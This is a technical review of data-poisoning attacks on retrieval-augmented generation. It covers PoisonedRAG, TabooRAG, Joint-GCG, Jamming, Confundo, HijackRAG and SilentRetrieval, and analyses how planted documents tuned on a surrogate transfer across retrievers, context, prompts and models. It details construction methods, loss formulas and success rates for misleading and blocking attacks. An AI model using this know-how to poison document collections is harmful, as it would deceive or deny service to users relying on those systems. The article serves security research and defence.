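# How attacks on retrieval-augmented generation transfer when the target's retriever, context size, evidence and prompt differ from the attacker's

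## What must an attacker guess about a retrieval-augmented system?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a large language model answers a question from documents fetched for that question. Researchers introduced the term in 2020, and developers now use the technique widely in chatbots, search engines and tools for searching company files. It gives a model access to text outside its training data, such as recent news or private records, and lets readers check an answer against its source documents.

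The same arrangement gives an attacker who can add a document to the collection some influence over the answers, without changing the model or the user's question. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes several routes: malicious edits if the collection comes from Wikipedia, fake news or purpose-built websites if it comes from the open web, and an insider if it belongs to a company.

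A document planted for this purpose is called a poisoned document. The attacker usually cannot see the deployed system, called the target system, and so tunes the document on a surrogate system, a stand-in built from models the attacker can use freely. The attack transfers if the document also works on the target, which depends on where the two systems differ.

### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the operator of a retrieval-augmented system collects documents, cuts them into chunks and stores each chunk in an index. For one experiment, Zou and colleagues cut the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words. The position of the cuts matters because later steps handle only chunks. For the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", which Zou and colleagues use as their running example, a sentence about someone becoming chief executive in 2019 is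 of little use if the person's name is in the previous chunk.

When the question arrives, the retriever scores the stored chunks against it. An older family of methods, of which BM25 is the standard example, compares words: a chunk scores well if it contains the question's words, and rare words count for more than common ones. Embedding retrievers compare meaning instead. One encoder, f_Q, turns the question Q into a list of numbers (an embedding), another encoder, f_T, does the same for each text T, and the score is the similarity of the two lists:

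S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Sim is usually the dot product or cosine similarity of the two vectors, and the two encoders may be the same model. If a user asks who "holds the position of Chief Executive Officer at OpenAI", a passage that uses only "CEO" shares fewer words with the question, so BM25 scores it lower, while a good embedding model should still place it near the question. Some operators combine both kinds of score, which is called hybrid search, and some add a reranker, a second model that reorders the candidates.

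The system keeps only the k best chunks, called the top-k. Zou and colleagues set k to five by default, as does *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the TabooRAG attack. The system then inserts the five chunks and the question into a prompt template, a fixed text that tells the model what to do with them. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the template tells the model to answer from the retrieved text and to reply "I don't know" if the answer is not there. The language model that receives this prompt and writes the answer is called the generator. If one of the five chunks is a gold document, one that contains the correct evidence, the answer should be Sam Altman.

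*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides this path into six stages, from the raw sources to the delivered response, and sorts 64 papers on attacks by where the attacker first intervenes. In 42 of them, the attacker plants content before retrieval begins. That content must then get through every later stage, and the attacker controls none of them.

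### What an outsider cannot see

For a given question, that leaves a fairly long list of unknowns:

- how the operator cuts documents into chunks, and whether anything screens new documents before they enter the index;
- which retriever the system runs: BM25, one of many embedding models, or a mixture, with or without a reranker behind it;
- the value of k;
- what else the collection contains on the subject, and in particular how many gold documents will sit beside the poisoned one;
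- the wording of the prompt template, including what it tells the model to do when the sources conflict or look suspect;
- which language model generates the answer;
- how users will phrase the question.

Some of these are easier to find out than others. An operator may well advertise its language model, and software packages have defaults. Zou and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's ChatRTX, a framework for running RAG on one's own computer, comes with an embedding model that anyone can download. The collection is harder to know, because the competing evidence depends on everything else the operator has indexed and can change from week to week.

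Security researchers classify attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker can inspect its internals, a black-box attacker cannot, and "grey-box" loosely describes partial knowledge. Zou and colleagues define white-box and black-box by the retriever alone. Their white-box attacker has the retriever's parameters, while their black-box attacker can neither read those parameters nor query the retriever. Neither attacker can read the collection or query the language model, so their white-box attacker is grey-box with respect to the whole RAG system.

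Li and colleagues use a stricter black-box setting. Their attacker cannot see the retriever, the generator or which documents are retrieved, may plant one document per question, and may not query the target repeatedly. The Jamming attack of Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, one of the attacks they compare with their own, is also called black-box, but it queries the target thousands of times while tuning its document. Success with that much access is weak evidence about transfer, because the attacker has tuned the document on the target itself.

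The attacker's aim varies too. In a misleading attack, the system gives a wrong answer that the attacker chose, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. In a blocking attack, the system refuses or fails to answer a harmless question. Xu and colleagues classify the first as an attack on integrity and the second as an attack on availability, two classical security properties. They also separate attacks on a fixed set of questions, which the attacker knows in advance, from attacks on unknown future questions about a topic. PoisonedRAG targets fixed questions, and by the same definition TabooRAG does too. In both, the attacker knows the question when writing the document, which removes much of the guesswork in the last item on the list above.

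### PoisonedRAG and the two-part document

Zou and colleagues present PoisonedRAG as the first knowledge corruption attack on RAG. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can construct strings of meaningless characters that a retriever returns for many unrelated questions, though these strings contain no information that would lead the system to the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues tested such strings on Natural Questions (NQ), a standard set of questions with a collection of 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. The retriever returned nearly all of them, but the system gave the attacker's answer to 1% of the questions.

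PoisonedRAG starts from an optimisation problem. The attacker picks target questions and a wrong answer for each, then looks for the set of planted texts that makes the system give the wrong answer to as many of the questions as possible. For each question, the model reads only the k texts the retriever returns. Solving this problem directly is hard because the attacker lacks access to most of the system, so Zou and colleagues replace it with two conditions on each planted text. The retrieval condition requires the text to be among the top k for its question. The generation condition requires a language model to give the wrong answer when that text is its only context.

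The second condition is a heuristic. A text that works on its own is more likely to work alongside other retrieved texts, but it may not, and an attacker with only a surrogate cannot check which texts the target will retrieve with it.

The two conditions can also conflict. A persuasive false passage may share too little with the question to rank in the top five, while a copy of the question would match closely but carry no false information. PoisonedRAG therefore builds each document by joining two parts, one for each condition. A language model writes the steering part, and the attacker checks it on a language model of their own, which took fewer than three attempts on average. In the black-box setting, the retrieval part is simply the question, on the reasoning that no other text resembles it more closely. This requires no knowledge of the retriever. In the white-box setting, the attacker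 changes the words of the retrieval part to raise the similarity score directly.

Zou and colleagues tested each part of the planted text alone and both parts together. They used 100 NQ questions, five planted documents per question, k = 5, and Google's PaLM 2 as the generator. With only the question as the planted text, the retriever returned every copy, and the attack success rate (ASR), the share of questions on which the attacker achieves their aim, was 3%. With only the steering part, the retriever returned 48% of the planted texts, and the ASR was 69%. With both parts, the retriever returned 96%, and the ASR was 97%.

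The retrieval part, a question added to the steering text, is not always needed. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages, the retriever returned the steering text alone 99% of the time, and the text misled the system on every question. On MS-MARCO, whose passages come from web pages, the retriever returned the steering text alone only 36% of the time, and adding the question raised the attack success rate from 57% to 91%.

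Planting five documents when the system retrieves only five (k = 5) favors the attacker. When nearly all of them are retrieved, the model's context contains almost nothing else. The success rate falls once k exceeds the number of planted documents. Later attacks, including TabooRAG, try to succeed with one document.

### Attack recall and success given retrieval

The two conditions suggest a way of reading any result in this field. Let attack recall be the share of attacked questions for which at least one poisoned document is among the retrieved texts, and let success given retrieval be the share of those questions on which the attacker's aim is met. Then

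ASR = attack recall × success given retrieval

This is the chain rule of probability, so the two factors need not be independent, but it does assume that the attack never succeeds unless a poisoned document is retrieved. Dropping that assumption adds a term, (1 − attack recall) × b, where b is the rate at which the attacker's preferred outcome occurs when no poisoned document is retrieved.

Li and colleagues' definition of success makes b zero, because they count an attack as successful only if the planted document was retrieved and the system no longer answers a question it could answer before the attack. Zou and colleagues count any response that contains the attacker's answer as a string, so an attack can score even when the planted document was not retrieved. One of their comparison attacks, an optimised string with nothing in it to attract the retriever, was never retrieved on NQ and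 still scored 2%. A b of that size is harmless for most purposes, since with recall at 82% it would add only about a third of a percentage point to the ASR.

Recall also needs a consistent unit. Zou and colleagues report the share of planted documents that are retrieved. An attack can still succeed on a question when only one or two of its five planted documents are retrieved, which is why the steering part alone could succeed on 69% of questions with a retrieval score of 48%.

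Li and colleagues report both recall and ASR for six attacks, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as the generator, the embedding model Contriever as the retriever, and k = 5. All six are blocking attacks. TabooRAG, tuned only on a surrogate, surrounds the subject of a question with invented circumstances that make answering look risky. Jamming adds an optimised string of characters, MutedRAG adds a harmful instruction meant to trigger the model's safety training, and WDoS adds a false safety warning about the retrieved text. AuthChain builds a chain of apparent evidence inside one document. AuthChain and PoisonedRAG were originally misleading attacks, but Li and colleagues replaced the wrong answer in each with a refusal, so the PoisonedRAG figure below is not comparable with the 97% above. The last column is the ASR divided by the recall.

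| Attack (NQ, GPT-5.2) | Attack recall | ASR | Success given retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabooRAG | 82.4% | 76.3% | 93% |
| PoisonedRAG, blocking variant | 89.1% (of documents) | 42.8% | 43–48% |
| AuthChain, blocking variant | 77.8% | 26.1% | 34% |
| WDoS | 36.1% | 25.0% | 69% |
| Jamming | 96.3% | 21.5% | 22% |
| MutedRAG | 94.4% | 5.6% | 6% |

PoisonedRAG has a range because its recall appears to be measured over documents, with five per question, while recall in the other rows is measured over questions. The retriever must have returned at least one of the five documents for at least 89% of the questions, so the success rate given retrieval is between 43% and 48%.

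Li and colleagues drew 200 questions from each dataset and then excluded those that the generator failed to answer without any attack. The percentages they report are consistent with 108 questions remaining for NQ, 153 for MS-MARCO and only 65 for HotpotQA. The exclusion is sensible, since counting those questions as blocked would have raised TabooRAG's ASR on NQ from 76.3% to 87.0%. But the remaining samples are small enough that one question changes the ASR on NQ by about a percentage point, and the results cover only questions that this particular system could already answer.

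Jamming has the highest recall in the table and one of the lowest success rates. Out of 108 questions, its document failed to reach the context on about four, and GPT-5.2 answered despite the document on about eighty more. TabooRAG failed mostly at retrieval. The retriever missed its document on 19 questions, and the model answered despite the document on about seven. If the target's retriever found every planted document and nothing else changed, TabooRAG's success rate would rise from 76% to about 93%, and Jamming's from 21.5% to about 22%. Changing the generator or the template could help Jamming far more, or do far more damage to TabooRAG. The effect of a difference between surrogate and target therefore depends on whether the attack was already failing mostly at retrieval or at generation.

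The ASR of WDoS rises from 25.0% on NQ to 87.7% on HotpotQA, mostly because recall, the first factor, rises from 36% to 100%. The false warning also works more often once it is retrieved, with success given retrieval rising from 69% to 88%. On MS-MARCO, where recall is 16%, the attack's ASR is only 8.5%.

A single change to the target can also move the two factors in opposite directions. When Li and colleagues added BM25 to the embedding retriever on NQ, TabooRAG's recall rose from 82.4% to 95.4% and its ASR from 76.3% to 84.3%, but success given retrieval fell from 93% to 88%. The fall has at least two possible explanations. Word matching may have brought in better competing evidence, so that the model more often answered despite the poisoned document. Or the poisoned document may have been as effective as before on the questions for which it was already retrieved, but less effective on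 the fourteen or so for which it was newly retrieved, which would lower the average. The totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and a difference of four or five questions may be partly noise.

Here the gain in recall was the larger effect. If success given retrieval had fallen to 80%, the ASR would have stayed at 76.3%, and an experiment that reported only the ASR would have shown no effect from hybrid search.

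## How is an attack tuned on a stand-in system?

An attacker tunes a poisoned document by writing a candidate, scoring it, then repeatedly revising and rescoring it. The black-box form of PoisonedRAG needs little of this tuning. Later attacks search for much longer, so the source of the score matters more. Ideally, the attacker would score candidates on the target itself, with its real retriever, competing documents and prompt template. An attacker who cannot do that has to build a substitute, and a long search on a substitute can produce a document that depends on features the target lacks.

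Four attacks cover most of the ways this tuning is done. *Joint-GCG* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searches for a string of tokens (the word fragments that language models read) using the internals of one retriever and one language model. The Jamming attack also searches for a string, but scores candidates using the target's replies. In TabooRAG, a language model rewrites a document until it passes two tests in a simulated system. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to write poisoned text, rewarding it for text that works under varied conditions. The main experiments on Joint-GCG and Confundo test misleading attacks, unlike those on Jamming and TabooRAG.

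| Attack | What scores a candidate | Access to the target while tuning | Other documents in the context while tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint-GCG | Gradients and losses from one retriever and one language model | Parameters of both models, and sight of the retrieved documents | The real top five |
| Jamming | The target's replies | Thousands of queries per question | Whatever the target retrieves |
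| TabooRAG | Two pass-or-fail tests | None | Four invented documents |
| Confundo | A reward from three embedding models and one small language model | None | None |

Joint-GCG is specified as a white-box attack. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker could also run it on a local copy of a plausible system, using that copy's two models as surrogates, and plant the result in a different system. Some of their experiments test this.

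### Token search with gradients

An attacker who has a model's parameters can compute a gradient, which estimates how much swapping one token for another would change the score. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) uses the gradient to shortlist promising swaps, runs the model on a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. Researchers first used GCG in 2023 against the safety training of chatbots. Joint-GCG applies the same search to a retriever and a generator together.

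Let Q be the question, d the poisoned document, T the wrong answer that the attacker wants, D the k retrieved documents and E the retriever's encoder. The search tries to make two losses small:

L_ret = −cos(E(Q), E(d))

L_gen = −log P(T | Q, D)

L_ret falls as the document becomes more similar to the question, and L_gen falls as the language model becomes more likely to write T. The search minimises a weighted sum,

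L = (1 − α) · L_gen + α · L_ret

in which L_gen counts only while the poisoned document is in the top k.

The retriever and the generator split text into tokens differently and have different vocabularies, so their gradients do not match token for token. Wang and colleagues train a small network on the tokens that both vocabularies contain, and use it to translate the retriever's gradient into the generator's vocabulary. They then spread that gradient over individual characters and average it over the generator's tokens.

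The weight α depends on how secure the document's rank is. Let P be the document's lead over the best genuine document, divided by the average gap between neighbours in the top k. Then

α = 1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−P))

The search concentrates on the answer when a document leads by two average gaps (α = 0.12) and on retrieval when it trails by two (α = 0.88). These values follow the formula in the conference version of *Joint-GCG* by Wang and colleagues. In the 2025 preprint, α rises with P, which would favor retrieval when the document least needs it, so the preprint probably contains an error.

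Wang and colleagues tested Joint-GCG with one component removed at a time, on three datasets and two language models. Removing the retriever's gradient lowered the ASR by about one point on average (they report two, but their table averages to one). Removing the retrieval loss when choosing among candidates lowered it by about three points. Ordinary GCG, which has neither, scored up to 25 points lower than Joint-GCG. The largest gap was on NQ, where 72% of GCG's documents reached the top five, compared with 99% of Joint-GCG's. Tuning for the answer alone can therefore push a document out of the context. All of these runs attacked the same retriever and model that the search had used, so they show that joint scoring makes the attack stronger on the surrogate, but not whether that advantage transfers to other systems.

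### How a document overfits its surrogate

A document overfits when tuning exploits features of the surrogate that the target lacks. Token search seems likely to cause this. Joint-GCG, for example, changes 32 tokens over 64 rounds without requiring the result to make sense, and it chooses every change based on how one pair of models responds to one set of documents.

Wang and colleagues changed these ingredients separately but do not present the results together. The table below gives the ASR on MS-MARCO with BGE, an embedding model, as the retriever. "Neighbours" are the other documents in the context during tuning.

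| How the document was tuned | Target: Llama3-8B | Target: Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 31% | 27% |
| On the target's model, with real neighbours | 87% | 92% |
| On the other model, with real neighbours | 41% | 41% |
| On the target's model, with invented neighbours | 41% | 37% |

Changing the language model removed most of the benefit of tuning. For Llama3, tuning on the right model added 56 points, and tuning on the wrong one added 10. Changing only the neighbours reduced the benefit about as much, which is more surprising because the retriever and language model were the same as the target's. GPT-4o-mini was given the correct answer and wrote ten invented neighbours for each question.

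Retrieval explains only a small part of that loss. With invented neighbours, 89% of the documents tuned for Llama3 still reached the top five, down from 99%. If retrieved documents had still succeeded 88% of the time, the ASR would have been about 79%, but it was 41%. With Contriever as the retriever, every document reached the context in both conditions, yet the ASR on Llama3 fell from 94% to 62%. This fits the definition of L_gen, the probability of the wrong answer given these retrieved documents, since the search can find a string that works beside them in particular.

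Wang and colleagues do not report how often the attack documents succeeded beside the invented neighbours. If those neighbours supported the correct answer unusually strongly, some of the drop may come from tuning that never worked rather than from overfitting.

A test of a defence called SmoothLLM supports this. SmoothLLM randomly alters characters in the input, at a rate of 5% in this experiment. With Contriever, it cut Joint-GCG's ASR on Llama3 from 94% to 53%, close to the 51% that the untuned documents achieved without any defence. Without an attack, it lowered the rate of correct answers only from 77% to 72%. Much of the gain from tuning therefore seems to have depended on the exact characters.

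Jamming is tuned on the target itself rather than a surrogate, but it can still overfit one configuration of that target. As Li and colleagues describe it, Jamming picks a token position at random, samples replacements, sends the resulting documents through the target and keeps changes that bring the reply closer to a refusal. It needs no gradients. In their tests, it took an average of 3,913 language-model calls per question, compared with 9 for TabooRAG.

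Because the score comes from the target, it already reflects the retriever, the neighbours and the template, so the attacker does not need to know any of them. But nothing in the search penalizes a string that works only with that template. When Li and colleagues switched to another general-purpose template after tuning, with Llama-3-8B as the generator, Jamming's ASR fell from 63.7% to 14.3%, while TabooRAG's went from 61.6% to 60.5%. Jamming's ASR also varied more between runs. Its average standard deviation over five runs was 4.2 points, twice that of TabooRAG, probably because random token changes lead to different local optima.

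### An invented context and two tests

TabooRAG is also tuned against invented neighbours, yet its documents transfer much better than Joint-GCG's did. This comparison cannot show why, because the two attacks differ in many ways, including that TabooRAG's documents are ordinary prose, its goal is a refusal instead of a specific wrong answer, and it uses newer models. One plausible reason is that a paragraph's meaning depends less on the surrounding text than a token string's effect does, but no experiment isolates this factor.

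A language model generates a small set of documents for each question to stand in for the target's collection. It writes m pseudo-gold documents, which appear to answer the question directly, and m distracting documents, which are on the subject but contain no direct evidence. Li and colleagues set m to half the surrogate's k, rounded down, so k = 5 gives two of each. The pseudo-gold documents don't have to be true, as long as they resemble evidence that would normally lead a model to answer. They are there to test whether a candidate document can overcome such evidence.

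The candidate, d, joins these four, and the attacker runs two tests. In the rank test, an embedding model scores all five documents against the question. If C is the set of four competitors and S is the similarity score, the candidate passes when

|{x in C : S(Q, x) > S(Q, d)}| < τ

With the threshold τ at its default of 3, third place out of five is enough.

In the refusal test, the surrogate language model receives the question and all five documents in a prompt template, and another model judges whether the reply is a refusal. Reviewers checked 17,300 of the judge's decisions in the main experiments and found false positive and false negative rates both below 1%.

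The attacker accepts a document only if it passes both tests:

V(d) = I_rank(d) × I_refusal(d)

where each I is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The rank test goes first because it is cheap. After a failure, the writing model learns which test the document failed and tries again, for at most 20 attempts in each of two rounds.

Requiring both passes should help transfer, since a document that fails either condition on the target is useless. Joint-GCG's weighted sum lets a large gain on one loss offset a setback on the other, while TabooRAG's product does not. However, a pass-or-fail test treats a document that barely ranks third the same as one that ranks first, and the search stops as soon as it finds either. Stopping early, after about seven iterations per question on average, may limit overfitting, but it also means that some accepted documents pass by a small margin, which a different retriever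 or different competing documents could erase.

The rank test seems to be the weaker of the two. On NQ, the search found a document that met the surrogate's criteria for 98.0% of the 200 questions, but recall on the target was 82.4%, and retrieval accounted for most of the attack's failures there. A likely cause is that beating two of four invented documents is much easier than reaching the top five among 2.7 million real passages. A mismatch between embedding models is a less likely cause, because recall was still only 85.2% when Li and colleagues used the target's own retriever for the rank test (with Qwen3-32B as the writing model).

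It is reasonable to infer that competing evidence during tuning prepares a document for competing evidence on the target, but this is untested. None of Li and colleagues' ablations removes the rank test or the competing context. They do not compare the default with tuning on the candidate alone, or with a context of twenty invented documents.

The strategy library stores general approaches that worked on the surrogate for earlier questions, so that the writing model can reuse them for similar ones. Removing it lowered success on the surrogate from 98.0% to 73.5% and the ASR on GPT-5.2 from 76.3% to 46.3%. The drop was 5.5 points larger on the target. This may be because an approach that has already worked on several questions depends less on the quirks of one model, but the difference is not large, and the two rates cover different sets of questions.

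Attack documents written in prose can also overfit to the surrogate model. When GPT-5.2 was the surrogate, the documents blocked GPT-5.2 on 90.7% of questions and the other eight models on an average of 60%. With the much smaller Llama-3-8B as the surrogate, the rate was lower on the surrogate itself, at 77.6%, but higher on the other models, at an average of 72%.

### A reward averaged over variations

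TabooRAG runs a new search for every question. Confundo does most of its searching in advance, by fine-tuning a small language model, Qwen3-0.6b, to write poisoned texts of at most 40 tokens. Hu and colleagues use reinforcement learning: the model writes several texts for a question, each text receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. For a text p and a question q, the reward is

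R(p) = R_ret(p, q) + R_gen(p, q) + R_lex(p, q) + R_ppl(p)

- R_ret, the retrieval term, adds a word-overlap score, taken from part of the BM25 formula, to the average cosine similarity between p and q in three embedding models.
- R_gen, the generation term, is 1 if a surrogate language model gives the attacker's answer after reading p, and 0 otherwise.
- R_lex, the rewording term, is the average of R_ret + R_gen over several paraphrases of the question.
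- R_ppl, the fluency term, is the negative of the text's perplexity, a measure of how hard the text is for a language model to predict.

Perplexity can reach the tens, while cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so Hu and colleagues rescale the terms before adding them.

They also prepare for the possibility that the target will cut the text in two when it divides documents into chunks. During training they split each text at a random point, compute the reward for both fragments and use the higher one:

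max(R(p_prefix), R(p_suffix))

The writer cannot know where its text will be split, so it does better with text that leaves a usable fragment on at least one side of any split. One good fragment is enough, both for the maximum and for the attack itself.

The surrogate language model reads p as its only context, as in PoisonedRAG's generation condition, and this setup has the same weakness. In this respect, Confundo simulates less of the target than TabooRAG does. Hu and colleagues report no version trained with competing documents, so their results don't show how much such training would add.

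They did remove other parts of the training. The table gives the results for a target whose generator is Llama3-8B, a model from a different family than the surrogate. The last column is derived from the two before it.

| Training | Retrieval rate | ASR | Success given retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100% | 88% | 88% |
| Without retrieval optimisation | 66% | 61% | 92% |
| Without stealthiness optimisation | 93% | 72% | 77% |
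| Without pipeline optimisation | 91% | 59% | 65% |
| Without generation optimisation | 5% | 6% | not meaningful |

Without the retrieval term, fewer texts reached the context, but those that did worked as well as before. When pipeline optimisation was removed, most texts were still retrieved but many no longer changed the answer, as one would expect if chunking left fragments that matched the question but had lost the false claim. Hu and colleagues do not define "pipeline optimisation", but it probably means the random split and may include the paraphrases. The ablation therefore supports training for variation in general but does not show which kind helped.

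The rewording term has some indirect support. Hu and colleagues report that Confundo's ASR fell by 7% on paraphrased questions, while the ASR of rival attacks fell by 40–50%. This is weaker evidence than an ablation because the attacks differ in many respects.

Stealthiness optimisation adjusts the text's length and fluency to keep it from looking suspicious. Removing it lowered the attack success rate by 16 points even with no filter in place, so fluent text also seems to work better on the generator.

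The last row is odd because a writer with no reward for the answer should still have learned to match the question, yet the target retrieved only 5% of its texts. Those texts had the lowest perplexity of any version, so training may have drifted towards fluent, bland writing once the generation term no longer offset the fluency term. Each ablation therefore measures both the loss of one term and the changed balance among the others. With Qwen3-8b as the generator, the same version scored 9%, so at least four of those nine points came from questions for which the target had not retrieved the poisoned text. Such accidental successes are not negligible when the ASR is this low.

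Confundo averages similarity scores over three embedding models, and this is the part of its method most directly aimed at an unknown retriever. If a phrase raises the score by 0.3 in one model because of a quirk of its training, and does nothing in the other two, the average rises by only 0.1. A phrase that raises the score by 0.2 in all three models raises the average by twice as much, and is more likely to work in a fourth model. Averaging cannot remove a quirk that all three models share, and a high score in one model can still offset a low score in another. Rewarding the lowest of the three scores instead would prevent the second problem.

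Hu and colleagues tested the averaging by training with each embedding model alone. The single-model versions did well mainly against targets with the same retriever, while the version trained on all three did better both against those targets and against retrievers not used in training. Among the four attacks, this ablation is the clearest test of transfer. The 88% in the table above doesn't measure transfer to an unseen retriever, because the default target in these experiments uses bge-small-en-v1.5, one of the three embedding models used to compute the reward.

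## Does a document tuned for one retriever reach the context of another?

A document tuned for one retriever usually reaches the context of another, but the loss from changing the retriever ranges from about two to about thirty percentage points. Documents that rank highly because they restate the question transfer well, since nearly every retriever gives such text a high score. Transfer is weaker when the attacker has fitted the document to one embedding model. Several published results that seem to show tuning transferring are hard to interpret, because the untuned document might have reached the context anyway.

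### Why a restated question ranks well on most retrievers

Retrievers differ in design, but they are all built to give a high score to text that is close to the question. An attacker who restates the question in a document exploits this and needs to know very little about how a particular retriever works.

For word matching, the formula shows why. In Confundo's reward, Hu and colleagues use the term-frequency part of BM25. For a question of |q| words and a text of |p| words, it is

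Σ f_i / (f_i + k₁ · (1 − b + 2b·|p| / (|q| + |p|)))

where f_i is the number of times the question's i-th word occurs in the text, and the usual settings are k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75. Take a question of eight different words. A 40-word text that contains the whole question once scores about 2.5, while a 40-word text that contains four of the words once each scores about 1.2. Full BM25's weighting of rare words changes the scores but leaves the text with all eight words ahead.

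The formula also penalises length. The question alone, at eight words, would score 3.2, so adding 32 words of false information lowers its score by about a quarter.

Many embedding retrievers use the same encoder for questions and texts. If such a retriever compares embeddings by cosine similarity, a text identical to the question scores 1, the highest possible score, whatever data the encoder was trained on.

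Retrievers with two separate encoders offer no such guarantee. The text encoder embeds the copied question and the question encoder embeds the user's question, so the two embeddings may differ, though training should still place them fairly close together. A passage that answers the question can therefore score higher than a copy of it. The guarantee also fails for a single encoder that uses the dot product, because a text with a longer vector can outscore an exact copy. The E5 models are an intermediate case because they use one encoder but label each input as a question or a passage, which gives identical wording slightly different embeddings. Most of the embedding models in the experiments below, including Contriever, BGE and E5, use a single encoder, so the results are weaker evidence about targets with two.

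A poisoned document must also carry the attacker's content, which moves its embedding away from the question's. How far it moves depends on the embedding model, so a mismatch between the attacker's retriever and the target's can begin to matter here.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *HIJACKRAG*, measured how much retrieval depended on restating the question in the document. Their attack makes a system print a fixed phrase instead of an answer. Each attack document contains the question, a passage that diverts the language model from it, and an instruction to print the phrase. The retriever returned at least 98% of these documents on each of three datasets, but none when the question was left out.

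A document also seems easier to retrieve when the question makes up more of it. MutedRAG and WDoS, two of the blocking attacks that Li and colleagues tested, both include the question but aren't tuned against a retriever. MutedRAG adds only a short instruction, and its recall on MS-MARCO was 82%. WDoS adds a longer safety warning, and its recall was 16%. The warning probably lowers recall by making the question a smaller part of the document, although it also differs from the instruction in wording.

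### Rerunning an attack on several retrievers

Zhang and colleagues first ran HijackRAG separately on three retrievers: Contriever, a version of Contriever fine-tuned on MS-MARCO (Contriever-ms), and ANCE, another embedding model. Each retriever returned at least 97% of the planted documents made for it. In a second experiment, they planted documents made for one retriever in a system that used another, and the share returned fell to between 70% and 92%.

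Rerunning the attack shows that an attacker who knows the retriever can succeed on all three. It does not show what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong retriever, because the attacker tunes new documents for each one. Many papers report only this kind of experiment, and readers can easily mistake high scores across retrievers for evidence of transfer.

Attacks built without a retriever are an exception. The black-box form of PoisonedRAG produces the same document whatever retriever the target uses, so running it on several retrievers does test transfer. HijackRAG also has a form that Zhang and colleagues call black-box, but it uses a retriever's encoders to score a pool of diverting passages and keeps the five that give the best match to the question, so its documents depend on the source retriever.

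The table shows results on NQ when documents made for one retriever are planted in a system that uses another. ASR is the share of questions for which the system printed the attacker's phrase. Each row gives both directions of transfer without identifying them, because the original labels don't make clear which retriever the documents were made for.

| Retrievers | Planted documents retrieved | ASR |
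|---|---|---|
| Same retriever for source and target | 99–100% | 85–95% |
| Contriever and Contriever-ms | 84% one way, 92% the other | 79%, 80% |
| Contriever and ANCE | 70% one way, 86% the other | 63%, 86% |
| Contriever-ms and ANCE | 91% one way, 92% the other | 83%, 94% |

Zhang and colleagues report retrieval as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall. They plant five documents per question and retrieve five, so precision, recall and F1 all equal the share of planted documents that are retrieved.

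The loss is surprisingly large for an attack that edited no tokens. The same-retriever scores match those of the black-box form, which uses the source retriever only to choose among ready-made passages. The chosen passages appear to have diluted the question very little on that retriever but more on another. A control with randomly chosen passages would show whether the choice helped at all on the new retriever. Zhang and colleagues report no transfer results for the white-box form, which uses gradients to edit the question itself and would presumably lose more.

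Contriever-ms is Contriever fine-tuned on MS-MARCO, yet transfer between the two was no better than between Contriever-ms and ANCE. The standard version of ANCE was also trained on MS-MARCO, so shared training data may matter more than a shared starting model. Three retrievers are too few to establish this, but the idea is worth testing because many popular embedding models share training data.

The attack success rate fell less than retrieval did. Averaged over the six mismatched cases, the share of documents retrieved fell from nearly 100% to 86%, while the attack success rate fell from 90% to 81%. As with PoisonedRAG, the attack can succeed with only some of its five documents in the context, whereas an attacker who plants a single document needs that document to be retrieved.

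### How much of the tuning survives

The retriever has much more influence on the document in Joint-GCG, because the search follows the retriever's gradients and edits individual tokens. Wang and colleagues tuned documents for 100 MS-MARCO questions on either Contriever or BGE, then planted them in a system with the other retriever. They measured whether each document reached the top five, but not whether it changed the answer. The ranges below cover tuning with two language models, Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B.

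| Target's retriever | Untuned | Tuned on the other retriever | Tuned on the target's retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 98% | 96–100% | 100% |
| BGE | 70% | 80–87% | 99% |

The untuned document, which already contained the question, reached Contriever's top five 98% of the time, so tuning could add almost nothing. Wang and colleagues take the high rates on Contriever as a sign that some features learned on BGE work across retriever architectures, but the rates would be much the same if none of the tuning had transferred.

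The transfer from Contriever to BGE looks weaker but is better evidence, because there was room for improvement. A simple measure is the share of the possible gain that survives the change of retriever:

retained gain = (r_other − r_untuned) / (r_target − r_untuned)

where r is the share of documents that reach the top five after tuning on the other retriever, after no tuning, and after tuning on the target's own retriever. For BGE, the retained gain is 17 points out of 29 with Llama3, or 59%, and 10 out of 29 with Qwen2, or 34%. For Contriever, the denominator is only two questions, so the ratio means little.

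Some of the tuning therefore transfers. One plausible reason is that the search finds both words related to the question, which help on most retrievers, and odd fragments that help only on the model whose gradients guided the search. Wang and colleagues do not separate the two.

A mismatch in the competing documents reduced retrieval almost as much as a mismatch in the retriever. Tuning on BGE itself with invented competing documents brought 84–89% of the tuned documents into the top five, compared with 80–87% for tuning on the wrong retriever with real ones. An attacker who knows the retriever but not the collection may be only slightly better off than one who knows the collection but not the retriever.

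*SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tested a more varied set of retrievers. The attack starts from the top-ranked genuine passage for the question and edits several tokens at a time using gradients from Contriever, while keeping perplexity below a limit. A language model then adds a sentence with the false claim. On Contriever, the planted document reached the top ten for 84.6% of NQ questions and 81.3% of MS-MARCO questions. On retrievers not used for tuning, the average was 17 to 20 points lower, at 64.7%. These retrievers included commercial embedding models and ColBERT, which stores a vector for each token instead of one for the whole text.

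Replacing the 361,000-passage NQ collection with a sampled test built from 21 million Wikipedia passages lowered the rate to 74.2%. Changing the retriever lowered it about twice as much. An average over such different retrievers may also hide a wide range of rates.

This result has the same baseline problem as the transfer from BGE to Contriever. The attack starts from a passage that already ranks first, so the unedited passage with the false claim attached might also reach the top ten on many retrievers. Qian intends the edits only to keep the document retrievable once the claim is added, not to improve on the original passage's rank. The 64.7% is a fair estimate of how often the finished document reaches another system's context, but it does not show how much the tuning contributed.

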